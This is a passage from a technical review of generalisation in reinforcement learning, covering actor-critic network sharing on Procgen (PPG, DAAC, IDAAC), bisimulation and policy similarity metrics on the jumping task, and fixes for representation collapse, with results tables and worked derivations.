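Raileanu and Fergus found several signs that PPO memorises levels. In one Ninja level, the value predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly with each step, which requires knowing how much of the level is left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend and did better on new levels. In most games, agents with larger value errors also had higher test scores. This correlation is weaker evidence because the agents were trained on different numbers of levels, and training on more levels both makes values harder to memorise and improves the policy.

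Raileanu and Fergus also changed the backgrounds of 1,000 screens. PPO's representations changed more than those of their own agents, but the methods did not differ significantly in how much their action probabilities changed. Raileanu and Fergus regard the second result as inconclusive because some of Procgen's 15 actions have identical effects.

### The case for sharing

In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) tested an obvious remedy, giving the actor and the critic separate networks. With PPO on Procgen, the agent learned far less this way than with a shared network, and in many games it made no visible progress even on its training levels.

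Value prediction also trains the network to recognise what is on the screen. The actor's learning signal is sparse and noisy because it depends on whether a randomly chosen action happened to turn out well, but the critic has a numerical target for every screen. To predict that target, the network has to detect enemies, platforms and obstacles, which the actor also needs to detect.

Cobbe and colleagues designed phasic policy gradient (PPG) to keep this benefit. PPG trains separate policy and value networks, but after every 32 rounds it pauses to train the policy network to predict values as well, with a penalty for changing its action probabilities. It learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. However, they were aiming for faster learning and did not test PPG on levels held back from training.

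### Predicting advantages and hiding progress

Raileanu and Fergus also kept an extra prediction task for the policy network, but replaced the value with the advantage. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it once and then following the policy, minus the value of the state. Their algorithm, decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), trains the policy network to maximise

J_π + α_s · S − α_a · L_A

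where J_π is PPO's usual objective, S is a bonus for trying varied actions, and L_A is the mean squared error of the predicted advantages. The weights α_s and α_a set the importance of the last two terms. A separate value network provides the estimates needed to calculate advantages, but its errors never alter the policy network. It makes nine passes over each batch of experience, while the policy network makes one.

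Advantages can depend much less on the length of a level than values do. If waiting for one step in Ninja only delays the goal, its advantage is (γ − 1) times the value, or about −0.0098 in the black level and −0.0095 in the blue one, so the network can predict both well without telling the levels apart. But a fatal move has an advantage of −9.76 in the black level and −9.51 in the blue one, a gap as large as the difference in value. Predicting advantages wouldn't have helped in the two chains either, where the wrong first action has an advantage of −1.9 in one and −5.7 in the other. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical explanation for the benefit of predicting advantages.

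A second version, IDAAC (the I stands for "invariant"), tries to hide the level's identity from the policy. An additional network, the discriminator, receives the representations of two screens from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first came earlier. The policy network's training includes the loss

L_E = −½ log D − ½ log(1 − D),

which is smallest when D = ½, so that the discriminator can only guess. This discourages the representation from encoding how many steps remain. It hides the level's identity only indirectly, though. A background that stays the same throughout a level says nothing about which screen came first, so this loss gives the network no reason to ignore it.

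### Results on Procgen

Raileanu and Fergus followed the usual Procgen protocol on all 16 games, with easy levels and 25 million training steps. They ran each method ten times. The table gives scores as a percentage of PPO's, averaged over the games.

| Method | Main idea | Training levels | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | one shared network | 100 | 100 |
| Rand-FM | random filters applied to the image | 87.6 | 78.0 |
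| IBAC-SNI | less information in the representation, with added noise | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | training on blends of screens | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| PLR | more practice on levels with most left to learn | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | altered images | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | values taught to the policy network in phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | separate networks, predicted advantages | 131.0 | 162.3 |
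| IDAAC | DAAC with hidden progress | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC and IDAAC had the best test scores in 2021, while PPG did better on the training levels. Hiding progress added only 1.4 points to DAAC's test score, well within the variation between runs. The averages also conceal large differences between games:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | PPG, test | IDAAC, training | IDAAC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
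| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 11.2 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| Ninja | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 47.2 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
| Chaser | 4.1 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| CaveFlyer | 6.7 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Much of IDAAC's average gain over PPO comes from BigFish and Plunder. In the median game, its test score was about 36 per cent higher than PPO's. It did not improve on PPO in CaveFlyer and barely did in Maze, where the training score fell sharply. Even in Ninja, the gap between training and test scores grew from 1.4 to 2.1, because the agent improved more on the training levels. PPG trains its policy network to predict values and still beat IDAAC on five games, so value prediction can't always be harmful.

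Some of the scores are also close to chance. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that taking random actions in Heist scores 3.15 on new levels, about as much as either PPO or IDAAC. Scores depend on the test procedure too. In Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, as DAAC's published code does, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action.

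Two variants of DAAC help show where its gains come from. One kept the separate value network but trained the policy network to predict values instead of advantages. The other used a single network to predict both values and advantages. DAAC outperformed both variants in most games, but it did so on training levels as well as new ones, so memorised backgrounds can't fully explain the difference.

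### What actors and critics encode

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what the actor and critic networks encode. They begin with the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor needs to know only whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs to know how many parts are left, because that determines the value. A representation that is ideal for the critic is therefore useless to the actor, whose best policy with it would be to reject every part.

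Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. On Procgen, the separate actor's representation had 20 per cent less mutual information with the level the agent was in than PPO's shared representation did, and the separate critic's had 35 per cent more. One would expect this specialisation from the Ninja example. Separate networks also scored higher on both training and new levels, and beat a shared network with four times as many parameters.

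Garcin and colleagues connect level information to generalisation through a bound. The expected return on the training levels exceeds that on the full distribution by at most

√(2D² · I / n),

where I is the information about the level in the actor's representation, n is the number of training levels, and no value is larger than D/2 in size. For Ninja, with values up to 10 and 200 levels, D is 20. A representation that identified every level perfectly would have I = ln 200 ≈ 5.3, which gives a bound of 4.6. Reducing I by 20 per cent lowers the bound by about 11 per cent. It is only an upper limit, so a lower I doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

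The study also casts doubt on part of the 2021 explanation. PPO with separate networks did well without an extra prediction task, and adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference. This seems to contradict Cobbe and colleagues' poor results with separate networks. The results may differ because Garcin and colleagues used DAAC's schedule, which gives the critic nine training passes and the actor one. Cobbe and colleagues had found that PPO performs worse when its critic gets too little training. Much of DAAC's gain may therefore have come from training the critic well without changing the policy network.

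Value prediction can still help the actor, but Garcin and colleagues found that in PPG it improved performance only when the actor learned from large, diverse batches. Their explanation is that such batches favour features that predict value across many levels over features that identify a single level. They suspect that this effect matters more than what the network is trained to predict.

They also tested MICo, a reward-based metric that is a sampled relative of the on-policy bisimulation metric, by using it to shape the actor's representation. With PPO, a shared network retained 65 per cent of the information about the level that was available in its observations. Separating the networks reduced this to 52 per cent for the actor, and adding MICo raised it to 85 per cent. Across the algorithms they tested, applying MICo to the actor generally lowered performance.

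Researchers still disagree about how much the policy and value networks should share. *DNA* (2022) trains separate networks and then transfers knowledge from the value network to the policy network in a constrained phase, much as PPG does. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that a transformer shared by actor and critic trains stably only if the critic's updates don't change it. Separate transformers work about as well but use more resources. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopts DAAC because its policy has to work on new tasks.

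Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, instead give the critic the identity of the current level. They were concerned that a critic without this information predicts an average over levels, which makes mediocre actions in easy levels look better than expected and good actions in hard levels look worse. On Procgen they kept the shared layers but gave the critic a separate output for each of the 200 training levels. Returns on unseen levels rose by 40.8 per cent on average, and in Ninja from 3.39 to 4.39. (These scores are not comparable with those from 2021, because half the levels were hard and the agent always took its most probable action.) The change may also have reduced the need for the shared layers to encode the background, though we can't tell this from the returns alone.

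The actor never received the level number in these experiments. In a separate test with a simulated two-legged robot, giving the critic the terrain's identity raised the return on new terrains from 90.7 to 190.4. When Liu and colleagues also gave the actor this information, returns collapsed on both the training and new terrains.

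## The jumping task: equal rewards where different actions are needed

In the two chains and the Ninja levels, a reward-based comparison separates situations that call for the same action. In the jumping task, a very small video game, it makes the opposite error and groups situations that call for different actions. A block moves from left to right across a black screen and has to jump over a single obstacle. Each step earns the same reward wherever the obstacle stands, so the rewards don't indicate when to jump.

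### One jump at one exact distance

Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018), in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, devised the game to test whether an agent can learn a rule that people pick up after a few tries. The agent has two actions, right and jump. It clears the obstacle only if it jumps at one exact distance from it, measured in pixels. If it jumps anywhere else or doesn't jump, it hits the obstacle. Actions have no effect while the agent is in the air. Tasks differ only in the obstacle's position and the floor's height.

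The agent can decide when to jump using only its distance from the obstacle. But a network can also solve its training tasks by identifying each one from the obstacle's position and memorising the point on the screen where the agent has to jump. This approach fails as soon as the obstacle is moved to a position not seen in training.

Standard algorithms seem to do something like this. Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained agents on 6 of 1,271 tasks, and the agents solved all 6 but only 36 of the other 1,265. When the game screen appeared inside a larger black frame, at a random position that changed each episode, the number rose to as many as 1,263. The shifts make screen position useless as a cue, so the network has to rely on the distance to the obstacle. The designer has to know in advance that position doesn't matter, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe as trading supervision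 for generalisation.

They also used a discriminator to try to hide the task's identity from the network, much as IDAAC hides progress through a level. The network's internal representations no longer formed a separate cluster for each task, but the agent did no better on new tasks than one trained without the discriminator.

Agarwal and colleagues used a version with 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights, which makes 286 tasks. The agent trains on 18 of them and has to solve the other 268 from the image alone. It earns 1 at every step and another 100 for reaching the far side of the screen. In the original game, a full crossing earns 57 points at one point per pixel, so a successful run takes about 57 steps and includes one jump. The 18 training tasks give the agent about a thousand examples of the right action, only 18 of which are jumps.

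### Equal rewards at every step

In two tasks called Near and Far, the agent must jump over an obstacle, which is ten pixels further right in Far. The agent has to jump after 15 steps in Near and after 25 in Far. A successful run takes 57 steps in both tasks, because the agent moves one pixel to the right per step whether it is on the ground or in the air. Under the optimal policy, it earns a reward of 1 for each of the first 56 steps and 101 for the last.

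After 15 steps, the agent has to jump in Near and go right in Far. As in the two chains, nothing is random, so the on-policy bisimulation distance is the discounted sum of the differences in reward at each step. In any two of the 286 tasks, the agent earns the same reward at each of the 57 steps, so the distance between states reached after the same number of steps is always 0. A network that reproduced this metric exactly would have to choose the same action in Near and Far after 15 steps, and the agent would crash in one of them.

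The value guarantee holds with equality here. Both states have 42 steps to go and the same optimal value, as a distance of 0 requires. They differ only in the value of the action that the optimal policy doesn't take, and the distance doesn't depend on that value.

The true counterparts are the two states in which the agent has to jump, after 15 steps in Near and after 25 in Far. They have 42 and 32 steps to go. Their rewards agree for 31 steps. Then the run in Far earns its bonus while the run in Near earns 1, and for the next ten steps only the run in Near earns anything, ending with its own bonus. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor that Tachet des Combes and colleagues used in training, the distance is

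100γ³¹ + (γ³² + … + γ⁴¹) + 100γ⁴¹ ≈ 73.2 + 6.9 + 66.2 ≈ 146.

The metric therefore makes both errors. It treats a state where the agent has to jump as identical to one where jumping is fatal, and puts the first state at a distance of 146 from the state that requires the same jump. In a nearest-neighbour search, states at the same distance from the start always match perfectly, wherever the obstacle is.

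Agarwal and colleagues attribute the problem to the expected return from jumping, which depends on the obstacle's position. But at this discount factor the returns hardly differ, at 100.66 for the jump in Near and 100.73 for the jump in Far, because the reward from the extra steps in Near almost exactly offsets the discounting of the later bonus. The distance between the two states comes from the timing of the rewards. In the original game, which had no bonus, they would be only 6.9 apart, and the wrong match would still have a distance of 0.

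### Comparing both actions

The all-action metric can't assign zero distance to two states that need different actions, because it also compares the outcomes of wrong actions. The value inequality that Ferns and colleagues proved implies a distance below which two states must share a best action.

Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The argument behind the value inequality works for each action separately, so for any two states s and t

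|Q*(s, a) − Q*(t, a)| ≤ d(s, t) for every action a.

Let a* be the best action in s, and let Δ, the action gap, be the amount by which it beats the second-best. Moving from s to t can lower the value of a* by at most d(s, t) and raise the value of any other action by at most d(s, t). So in t, a* still beats every other action by at least

Δ − 2d(s, t),

which is positive whenever d(s, t) is less than Δ/2. The best action in s is then also the best in t.

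In Near, jumping after 15 steps is worth 100.66. If the agent misses the jump and hits the obstacle about 13 steps later, which roughly fits the dimensions of the original game, it earns about 12.2 before then. The action gap is therefore 88.4, and jumping must also be the right action in any state within half that gap, or 44.2. The state after 15 steps in Far requires a different action, so it must be at least 44.2 away. Its actual distance is 88.

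This argument doesn't cover states further apart than half the action gap, which include the true counterparts. Jumping in two counterpart states leads to successful runs that end ten steps apart, so the all-action distance between the states is at least the 146 computed above. It is exactly 146, because moving right makes both runs fail and end at the same time.

| States compared | Best actions | On-policy | All-action | PSM |
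|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near after 15 steps, Far after 15 | jump, right | 0 | 88 | 1.90 |
| Near after 15 steps, Far after 25 | jump, jump | 146 | 146 | 0 |
| Near after 5 steps, Far after 15 | right, right | 132 | 132 | 0 |
| Near after 25 steps, Far after 25 | either, jump | 0 | 88 | 1 |

The all-action metric therefore still places the wrong state closer (88) than the right one (146). With these rewards and this discount factor, a state where the agent must jump is always closer to a harmless stretch of floor in another task than to a jump over an obstacle in a different position. When one run succeeds and the other fails, the discounted differences in reward add up to no more than the value of the successful run, which is at most 101. When both succeed but finish at different times, each bonus counts as a separate difference, and the total is about 115 even for runs with 56 and 57 steps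 to go. A distance of 88 would serve as a warning, because it is well above the threshold of 44.2, but the metric wouldn't find the right match.

In 2010, Castro and Precup proposed copying actions from the nearest state under this metric, a method known as bisimulation transfer. Tao and colleagues note that the 2010 paper's performance bound covers only the effect of a single copied action, while a bad action early in a task can ruin the rest of it. In the jumping task, one wrong action at the point where the agent should jump is enough to ruin the attempt.

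An ordinary computer can calculate the all-action metric for the jumping task, although the usual complaint about this metric is the amount of computation it needs. The successful runs of the 286 tasks contain about 16,300 states, for which the general procedure of Ferns and colleagues would need around 10¹⁸ operations per round. But Castro showed that there is no need to compute Wasserstein distances when nothing is random, as in the jumping task. Each round then needs only about 500 million updates, one for each action and pair of states, and some 460 rounds reduce the error to 1 per cent.

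The metric's inputs are harder to obtain. It compares states of the training tasks with states of the test tasks, so computing it requires a list of every state in every test task, with the reward and next state for both actions. An agent could only get these by playing the test tasks and crashing in them, which zero-shot transfer rules out. It would also have to recognise when two images show the same state, which is easy with two rectangles on a black screen but impractical with camera images, where hardly any observation occurs twice. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treated bisimulation transfer as a benchmark with privileged information, not as a usable method.

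### From optimal actions to a representation

Their own method, policy similarity embeddings (PSEs), applies the PSM to the training tasks only. It trains the network to give similar embeddings, or representations, to states with similar optimal behaviour.

It begins with a good policy for each training task. In the jumping task the optimal actions are known, and the network learns to choose its own actions by imitating them. (Agarwal and colleagues also tested the method with imperfect policies.)

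The next step is to compute the PSM for each pair of tasks by dynamic programming, that is, by building up distances from those between later states. Because there is no randomness, the program can follow one optimal run in each task, numbering its states from the start. For state i of one run and state j of the other it sets D(i, j) to 0 if the optimal actions agree and 1 if they don't, and repeats the update

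d(i, j) = D(i, j) + γ · d(i + 1, j + 1)

until the numbers stop changing. When one run is shorter, its final state fills in for the missing ones. For Near and Far the table has 57 × 57 = 3,249 entries. The 18 training tasks form 153 pairs, which makes about half a million entries altogether.

Each optimal run has a single jump, and we let the policy go right wherever its choice makes no difference. Two states that are the same number of steps from their jumps are then at distance 0. If they are m and n steps away, with m ≠ n, the actions differ twice, once at each jump, and the distance is γᵐ + γⁿ. For the state where Near needs a jump and the state equally far from the start in Far, m = 0 and n = 10, so the distance is 1 + 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.90.

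The program then converts distances into similarities between 0 and 1 by setting

Γ(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)/β),

where β controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With β = 1, a distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1, and a distance of 1.90 gives 0.15.

Training matches each state y with the most similar state x̃ in another task (a positive pair) and uses the other states x′ of that task as contrasts. An extra layer turns each state's representation into a shorter vector, and s(x, y) is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss for y is

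L = −log [ Γ(x̃, y) · e^(λs(x̃, y)) / ( Γ(x̃, y) · e^(λs(x̃, y)) + Σ (1 − Γ(x′, y)) · e^(λs(x′, y)) ) ],

where the sum runs over the contrasts and λ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in angle. The loss falls when the positive pair moves together and when the contrasts move away from y. Ordinary contrastive learning treats all contrasts alike. Here each has the weight 1 − Γ, so a state that is at distance 0 from y drops out of the sum, and the loss never separates two states with identical optimal behaviour.

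Let y be the state where Far needs a jump, and suppose for simplicity that Near has only two states. One is the state where Near needs a jump, which is the positive partner, with Γ = 1. The other is ten steps before the jump and is a contrast, at distance 1.90 and with weight 0.85. With λ = 1, the loss is about 0.62 if the network gives both states the same cosine similarity with y. The loss falls to 0.11 if the network gives the partner a cosine of 1 and the contrast a cosine of −1.

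With on-policy bisimulation distances, the state in Near where the agent must jump would be paired as a positive example with the state in Far after 15 steps, where a jump is fatal. Its true counterpart, the state in Far where the agent must jump, would be treated as a negative example with almost full weight unless β is very large.

Finally, the network trains on the sum of the imitation loss and the contrastive loss, with the contrastive loss weighted by a coefficient α. Its success on new tasks then depends on whether it has learned to extract the distance to the obstacle from any image.

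### Results on unseen obstacles and floors

Agarwal and colleagues chose the 18 training tasks in three ways. The wide split spreads them over the range of positions and heights, so an agent mostly has to interpolate. The narrow split confines them to a smaller region and tests extrapolation. The random split picks them at random. They ran each method 100 times on each split, with different initial networks.

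Some runs also used RandConv, which applies a random filter to change an image's colours and textures but not its shapes. The Procgen comparison lists this method as Rand-FM. The scores in the table are average percentages of the 268 test tasks solved, and most come from *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning using Policy Similarity Embeddings* (Agarwal, 2021).

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
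|---|---|---|---|
| **Original images** | | | |
| Regularisation | 17.2 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Bisimulation transfer | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
| PSEs | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| **Images altered by RandConv** | | | |
| RandConv alone | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| RandConv with on-policy bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| RandConv with PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Adding on-policy bisimulation to RandConv made the agent worse on every split, and on the random split it cut the score by more than half. Adding PSEs improved the score on all three splits. On the wide split, RandConv alone solved 136 tasks, compared with about 111 when bisimulation was added and about 233 when PSEs were added.

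Individual runs with RandConv alone on the wide split had a standard deviation of 24.2 points, so one might solve a quarter of the test tasks and another three quarters. Averaging over 100 runs reduces the uncertainty in the mean to about 2.4 points, or about 1 point with PSEs, so chance can't explain the 36-point gap between the two. The 9-point loss from adding bisimulation is about three times its uncertainty, so it is probably real too, and the losses on the other two splits are much larger.

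Agarwal and colleagues tuned every method on a validation set from the wide split and kept the same settings for the other two splits. This may have slightly improved all the methods' results on the wide split. But PSEs also performed best on the other splits with RandConv, so careful tuning doesn't explain their lead.

Plots of the learned representations are consistent with the derivation. Agarwal reduced the representations to two dimensions and labelled each point by the agent's distance from the obstacle. With PSEs, points with the same label were close together even when they came from different tasks, and the states after the jump, where actions no longer matter, formed one overlapping curve. With the bisimulation metric, states at the same distance from the obstacle were separated, which Agarwal considers a likely cause of the poor generalisation.

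The 87 per cent is well below the 99.8 per cent that Tachet des Combes and colleagues reached by shifting the screen, in a larger set of tasks and with fewer training examples. The scores aren't strictly comparable, but when a designer already knows the right invariance, building it into the images can produce good generalisation without any measure of similarity. PSEs have to infer the invariance from the optimal actions, which are a strong form of supervision.

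### Where the PSM did not help

The PSM alone doesn't account for the gain. Agarwal and colleagues tried each metric both with the contrastive loss and with the plain distance matching typical of bisimulation methods, on the wide split and with RandConv:

| Metric | Plain distance matching | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy bisimulation | 41.4 | 23.1 |
| PSM | 17.5 | 87.0 |

With plain distance matching, the PSM scored 17.5 per cent, less than half of bisimulation's score and about a third of RandConv's, which uses no metric. So the 87 per cent doesn't show that replacing rewards with actions is enough. In the plots, states at the same distance from the obstacle again lie apart, although their PSM distance is 0. The network evidently didn't learn the metric, so the low score is weak evidence against the metric itself.

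Bisimulation did worse with the contrastive loss than with plain matching. One would expect this if the metric picks the wrong neighbours, since the contrastive loss relies on them directly. In the earlier table's comparison with PSEs, bisimulation used plain matching, which gave it the better of its two scores on the wide split, so the choice of loss didn't disadvantage it there.

The other exception is the narrow split without RandConv, where bisimulation transfer solved 17.9 per cent of the test tasks and PSEs solved 9.3 per cent. Bisimulation transfer had the exact rewards and moves of every test task, while PSEs had only images of the 18 training tasks. Bisimulation transfer also involved no learning, so its score on the two fixed splits was 48 of 268 tasks in every run. Plain regularisation did about as well as PSEs, solving 10.2 per cent.

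A similarity measure between training tasks is used to train the network to group certain training states together. If the obstacles in those tasks all stand in a small part of the screen, the network can reach a low loss without learning to locate obstacles elsewhere. RandConv seems to help, since adding it raised the score of PSEs on the narrow split from 9.3 to 52.4 per cent, but the agent still failed nearly half of the tasks.

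The low scores of bisimulation transfer also fit the distances computed above. If a training task has its obstacle in the same position as the test task and differs only in floor height, every state has a match at distance 0, and copying the matched state's action works. If no training task has its obstacle in that position, the nearest match for the state where the agent must jump is one where it should keep going right. Full knowledge of the test tasks doesn't prevent this, because the agent still chooses its match by reward.

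### Coloured obstacles

Ignoring colour is harmless in the original task, so Agarwal and colleagues added a variant in which colour determines the right action. The agent must jump over a red obstacle but run into a green one. It trains on the wide split with 18 tasks of each colour, then meets obstacles of both colours in new positions.

All methods could handle the green obstacles, which are easier because the agent doesn't need to time a jump. On the red ones, RandConv did worse than plain regularisation. Its random colour changes train the network to ignore the only feature that separates the two kinds of task. Ignoring colour merges states that need different actions, as the zero distance between Near and Far does, but the cause here is a designer's assumption about images rather than a coincidence of rewards.

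PSEs did better than both regularisation and RandConv on the red tasks. The PSM separates a red obstacle from a green one at the point where the agent should jump, because the optimal actions differ there, so nobody has to specify that colour matters. Adding PSEs to RandConv also recovered part of the performance lost to the random colours.

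## States that coincide because rewards average out or are all zero

In the jumping task, two states that need different actions coincide because their rewards match at every step. If the agent chooses actions at random, states can also coincide when their rewards match only on average. States can also coincide when the agent has not yet found any reward.

### A policy that tosses a coin

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states. In s1 the agent tosses a coin to choose between actions a0 and a1, and in s2 it tosses a coin to choose between a0 and a2. Action a0 earns 0 and leaves the agent where it is. Actions a1 and a2 each earn 1 and move the agent to s3, where it earns ½ at every step from then on.

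The average reward is ½ in all three states, so the on-policy bisimulation distance between any two of them is 0. This correctly reflects their equal values, which are all 5 at γ = 0.9. But the agent uses a1 only in s1 and a2 only in s2, so it can't follow its policy if it merges those two states. Agents often choose actions at random while they learn because they need to try different ones.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the order of two operations. The on-policy metric averages the rewards in each state and then takes the difference. Their revised metric takes the absolute difference for each pair of actions and then averages. It uses a distance G between state-action pairs and a distance U between states:

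G((x, a), (y, b)) = |R(x, a) − R(y, b)| + γ · (the average of U over the next states)

U(x, y) = the average of G((x, a), (y, b)) over the actions a and b that the policy picks in x and y

The two actions are independent draws, and so are the two next states. The new reward gap is never smaller than the old one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the revised distance exists, is unique and still limits the difference in value between two states.

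For s1 and s2, the two coin tosses have four equally likely outcomes, with reward gaps of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The average gap is ½, so

U(s1, s2) = ½ + (γ/4) · [U(s1, s2) + U(s1, s3) + U(s2, s3) + U(s3, s3)].

The distance from s3 to itself is 0. The gap between s1 and s3 is ½ whichever way the coin falls, and the agent stays in s1 half the time, which gives U(s1, s3) = 1/(2 − γ). The distance between s2 and s3 is the same. Substituting these values gives

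U(s1, s2) = 4 / ((2 − γ)(4 − γ)),

or about 1.17 at γ = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues print half this value, because their appendix uses ½ for two rewards that the example sets to 1. The slip is easy to see at γ = 0, where only the immediate gap counts. That gap averages ½, but the printed formula gives ¼. Their conclusion that the distance is positive still holds.

### What the revised distance measures

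A positive distance between s1 and s2 is useful only if each state is closer to itself than to the other. But when we compare s1 with itself, the two independent coin tosses still disagree half the time, so U(s1, s1) satisfies the same equation as U(s1, s2) and has the same value.

| Pair | On-policy distance | Revised distance (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | 0 | 1.17 |
| s1 and s1 | 0 | 1.17 |
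| s1 and s3 | 0 | 0.91 |
| s3 and s3 | 0 | 0 |

Under the revised distance, s1 is as far from itself as from s2, and closer to s3 than to itself, because the distance reflects the randomness of the rewards. It doesn't depend on which actions produced the rewards. If the agent used a1 in s2 as well, so that the two states had identical policies, the distance would still be 1.17. The total variation distance, which the PSM uses to compare actions, is ½ between the policies in s1 and s2 and 0 between the policy in s1 and itself.

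The revised distance also stops working once the agent has learned the task. The best action is a1 in s1 and a2 in s2. An agent that always takes the best action receives rewards of 1, ½, ½ and so on from either state, so the revised distance between them is 0 even though they need different actions. In general, the revised distance reduces to the on-policy one when neither the policy nor the environment is random. In the jumping task, it would still merge the state where the agent must jump with the one where a jump is fatal.

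### Results of the revised metric

Zhang and colleagues built their revision into two existing methods, MICo and SimSR, and added each version to DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns to control simulated bodies from images. They trained on nine DeepMind Control Suite tasks for a million steps, with three runs per method. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Task | DrQ-v2 alone | MICo | MICo, revised | SimSR | SimSR, revised |
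|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Hard | 572 | 307 | 963 | 95 | 857 |
| Cheetah Run | 691 | 483 | 791 | 767 | 848 |
| Quadruped Walk | 680 | 249 | 652 | 575 | 786 |
| Hopper Hop | 189 | 227 | 274 | 79 | 230 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 401 | 298 | 527 | 311 | 513 |

The original methods did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven of the nine tasks, so adding a reward-based distance usually hurt performance. One revised method beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and the other on all nine. Reacher Hard accounts for about a third of MICo's total gain and two fifths of SimSR's. TACO, a rival method that doesn't use bisimulation, averaged 560, more than either revised method. The scores for TACO and DrQ-v2 come from an earlier publication, with six runs each. On three robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the revised methods also learned faster and reached higher success rates, again over three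 runs.

The new order of operations probably did not produce these gains. In practice, methods such as SimSR learn from the absolute reward differences between pairs of sampled steps, not from an average reward for each state. A network that minimises squared error on these samples learns their average, so these methods were already averaging absolute differences. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives pseudo-code for SimSR that works this way.

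The revised methods also add a second network, which combines each current state's representation with the action taken there. They measure the distance between these combined vectors but still compare next states by their own representations. They also replace the discount factor with a learned weight c and weight the reward gap by 1 − c. Zhang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on three tasks, and performance fell in most cases. The second network may help because it can discard information to fit the distance while the state's own representation keeps it. The policy uses only the state's representation, so it could still tell apart two states with equal rewards.

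All these scores come from the tasks that the agents trained on. They show faster learning, but they don't test transfer to new environments.

### When every reward is zero

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so an untrained agent may go a long time without receiving any. Suppose the warehouse robot has so far only waited, and every reward it has received is 0. Setting all distances to 0 then satisfies the on-policy formula, because the right-hand side is |0 − 0| + γ · 0 = 0. The formula has only one solution, so the on-policy distance between any two states is 0, however the warehouse is laid out. A network that reproduces these distances gives every state the same representation, a failure known as collapse.

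The distances are again correct for the current policy, under which every state is worth 0. But the robot needs to tell Dock from Wet to find a better policy, and a collapsed representation makes that impossible. The all-action metric still gives a distance of 1 between Dock and Done, because it accounts for what would happen if the robot drove. An estimate from the robot's own experience couldn't include this, since the robot has never made a delivery.

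In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong relate the amount of collapse to the rewards. Suppose that moves are deterministic, and pick two states independently, each with the frequency with which the agent visits it in the long run. One step later, the two next states are again a random pair of the same kind, so their average distance is the same as before. Averaging both sides of the on-policy formula therefore gives

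average distance = average reward gap / (1 − γ).

If γ = 0.99 and the agent earns 1 on half of its steps and 0 on the rest, the average distance between states is 50. If it earns 1 on only one step in a thousand, two random states have different rewards about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the average distance is 0.2. The largest possible distance is 100 in both cases. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong checked the relation between average distance and average reward gap while training on a pole-balancing task. They used a weight of 0.5 in place of γ, and weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the reward gap. The ratio of average distance to average reward gap should then be 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, and it settled at these values.

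They also found the opposite failure in deep bisimulation for control (DBC), the method they set out to improve. DBC compares next states predicted by its own model of the environment. If the model places these states further apart than real states can be, the target distances grow and the network spreads its representations to match. The next predictions are then even further apart.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong propose three remedies:

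- **A limit on length.** No representation or predicted next state may be longer than half the largest possible distance. This prevents runaway growth.
- **Intrinsic rewards.** The agent earns a small bonus when its model predicts the next state badly. The bonus makes rewards differ between states and encourages exploration.
- **Inverse dynamics.** The network must also predict which action led from one state to the next. This requires it to keep information about what the agent can control, even when there are no rewards.

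In their version of pole balancing, the agent earns a reward only when the pole is within 1 per cent of the usual range of angles. DBC failed because its representations grew out of control, and limiting their length was enough to fix this. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a bisimulation metric, also solved the task, but failed when the input included twice as many random numbers as real measurements. DBC with length-limited representations and intrinsic rewards still succeeded.

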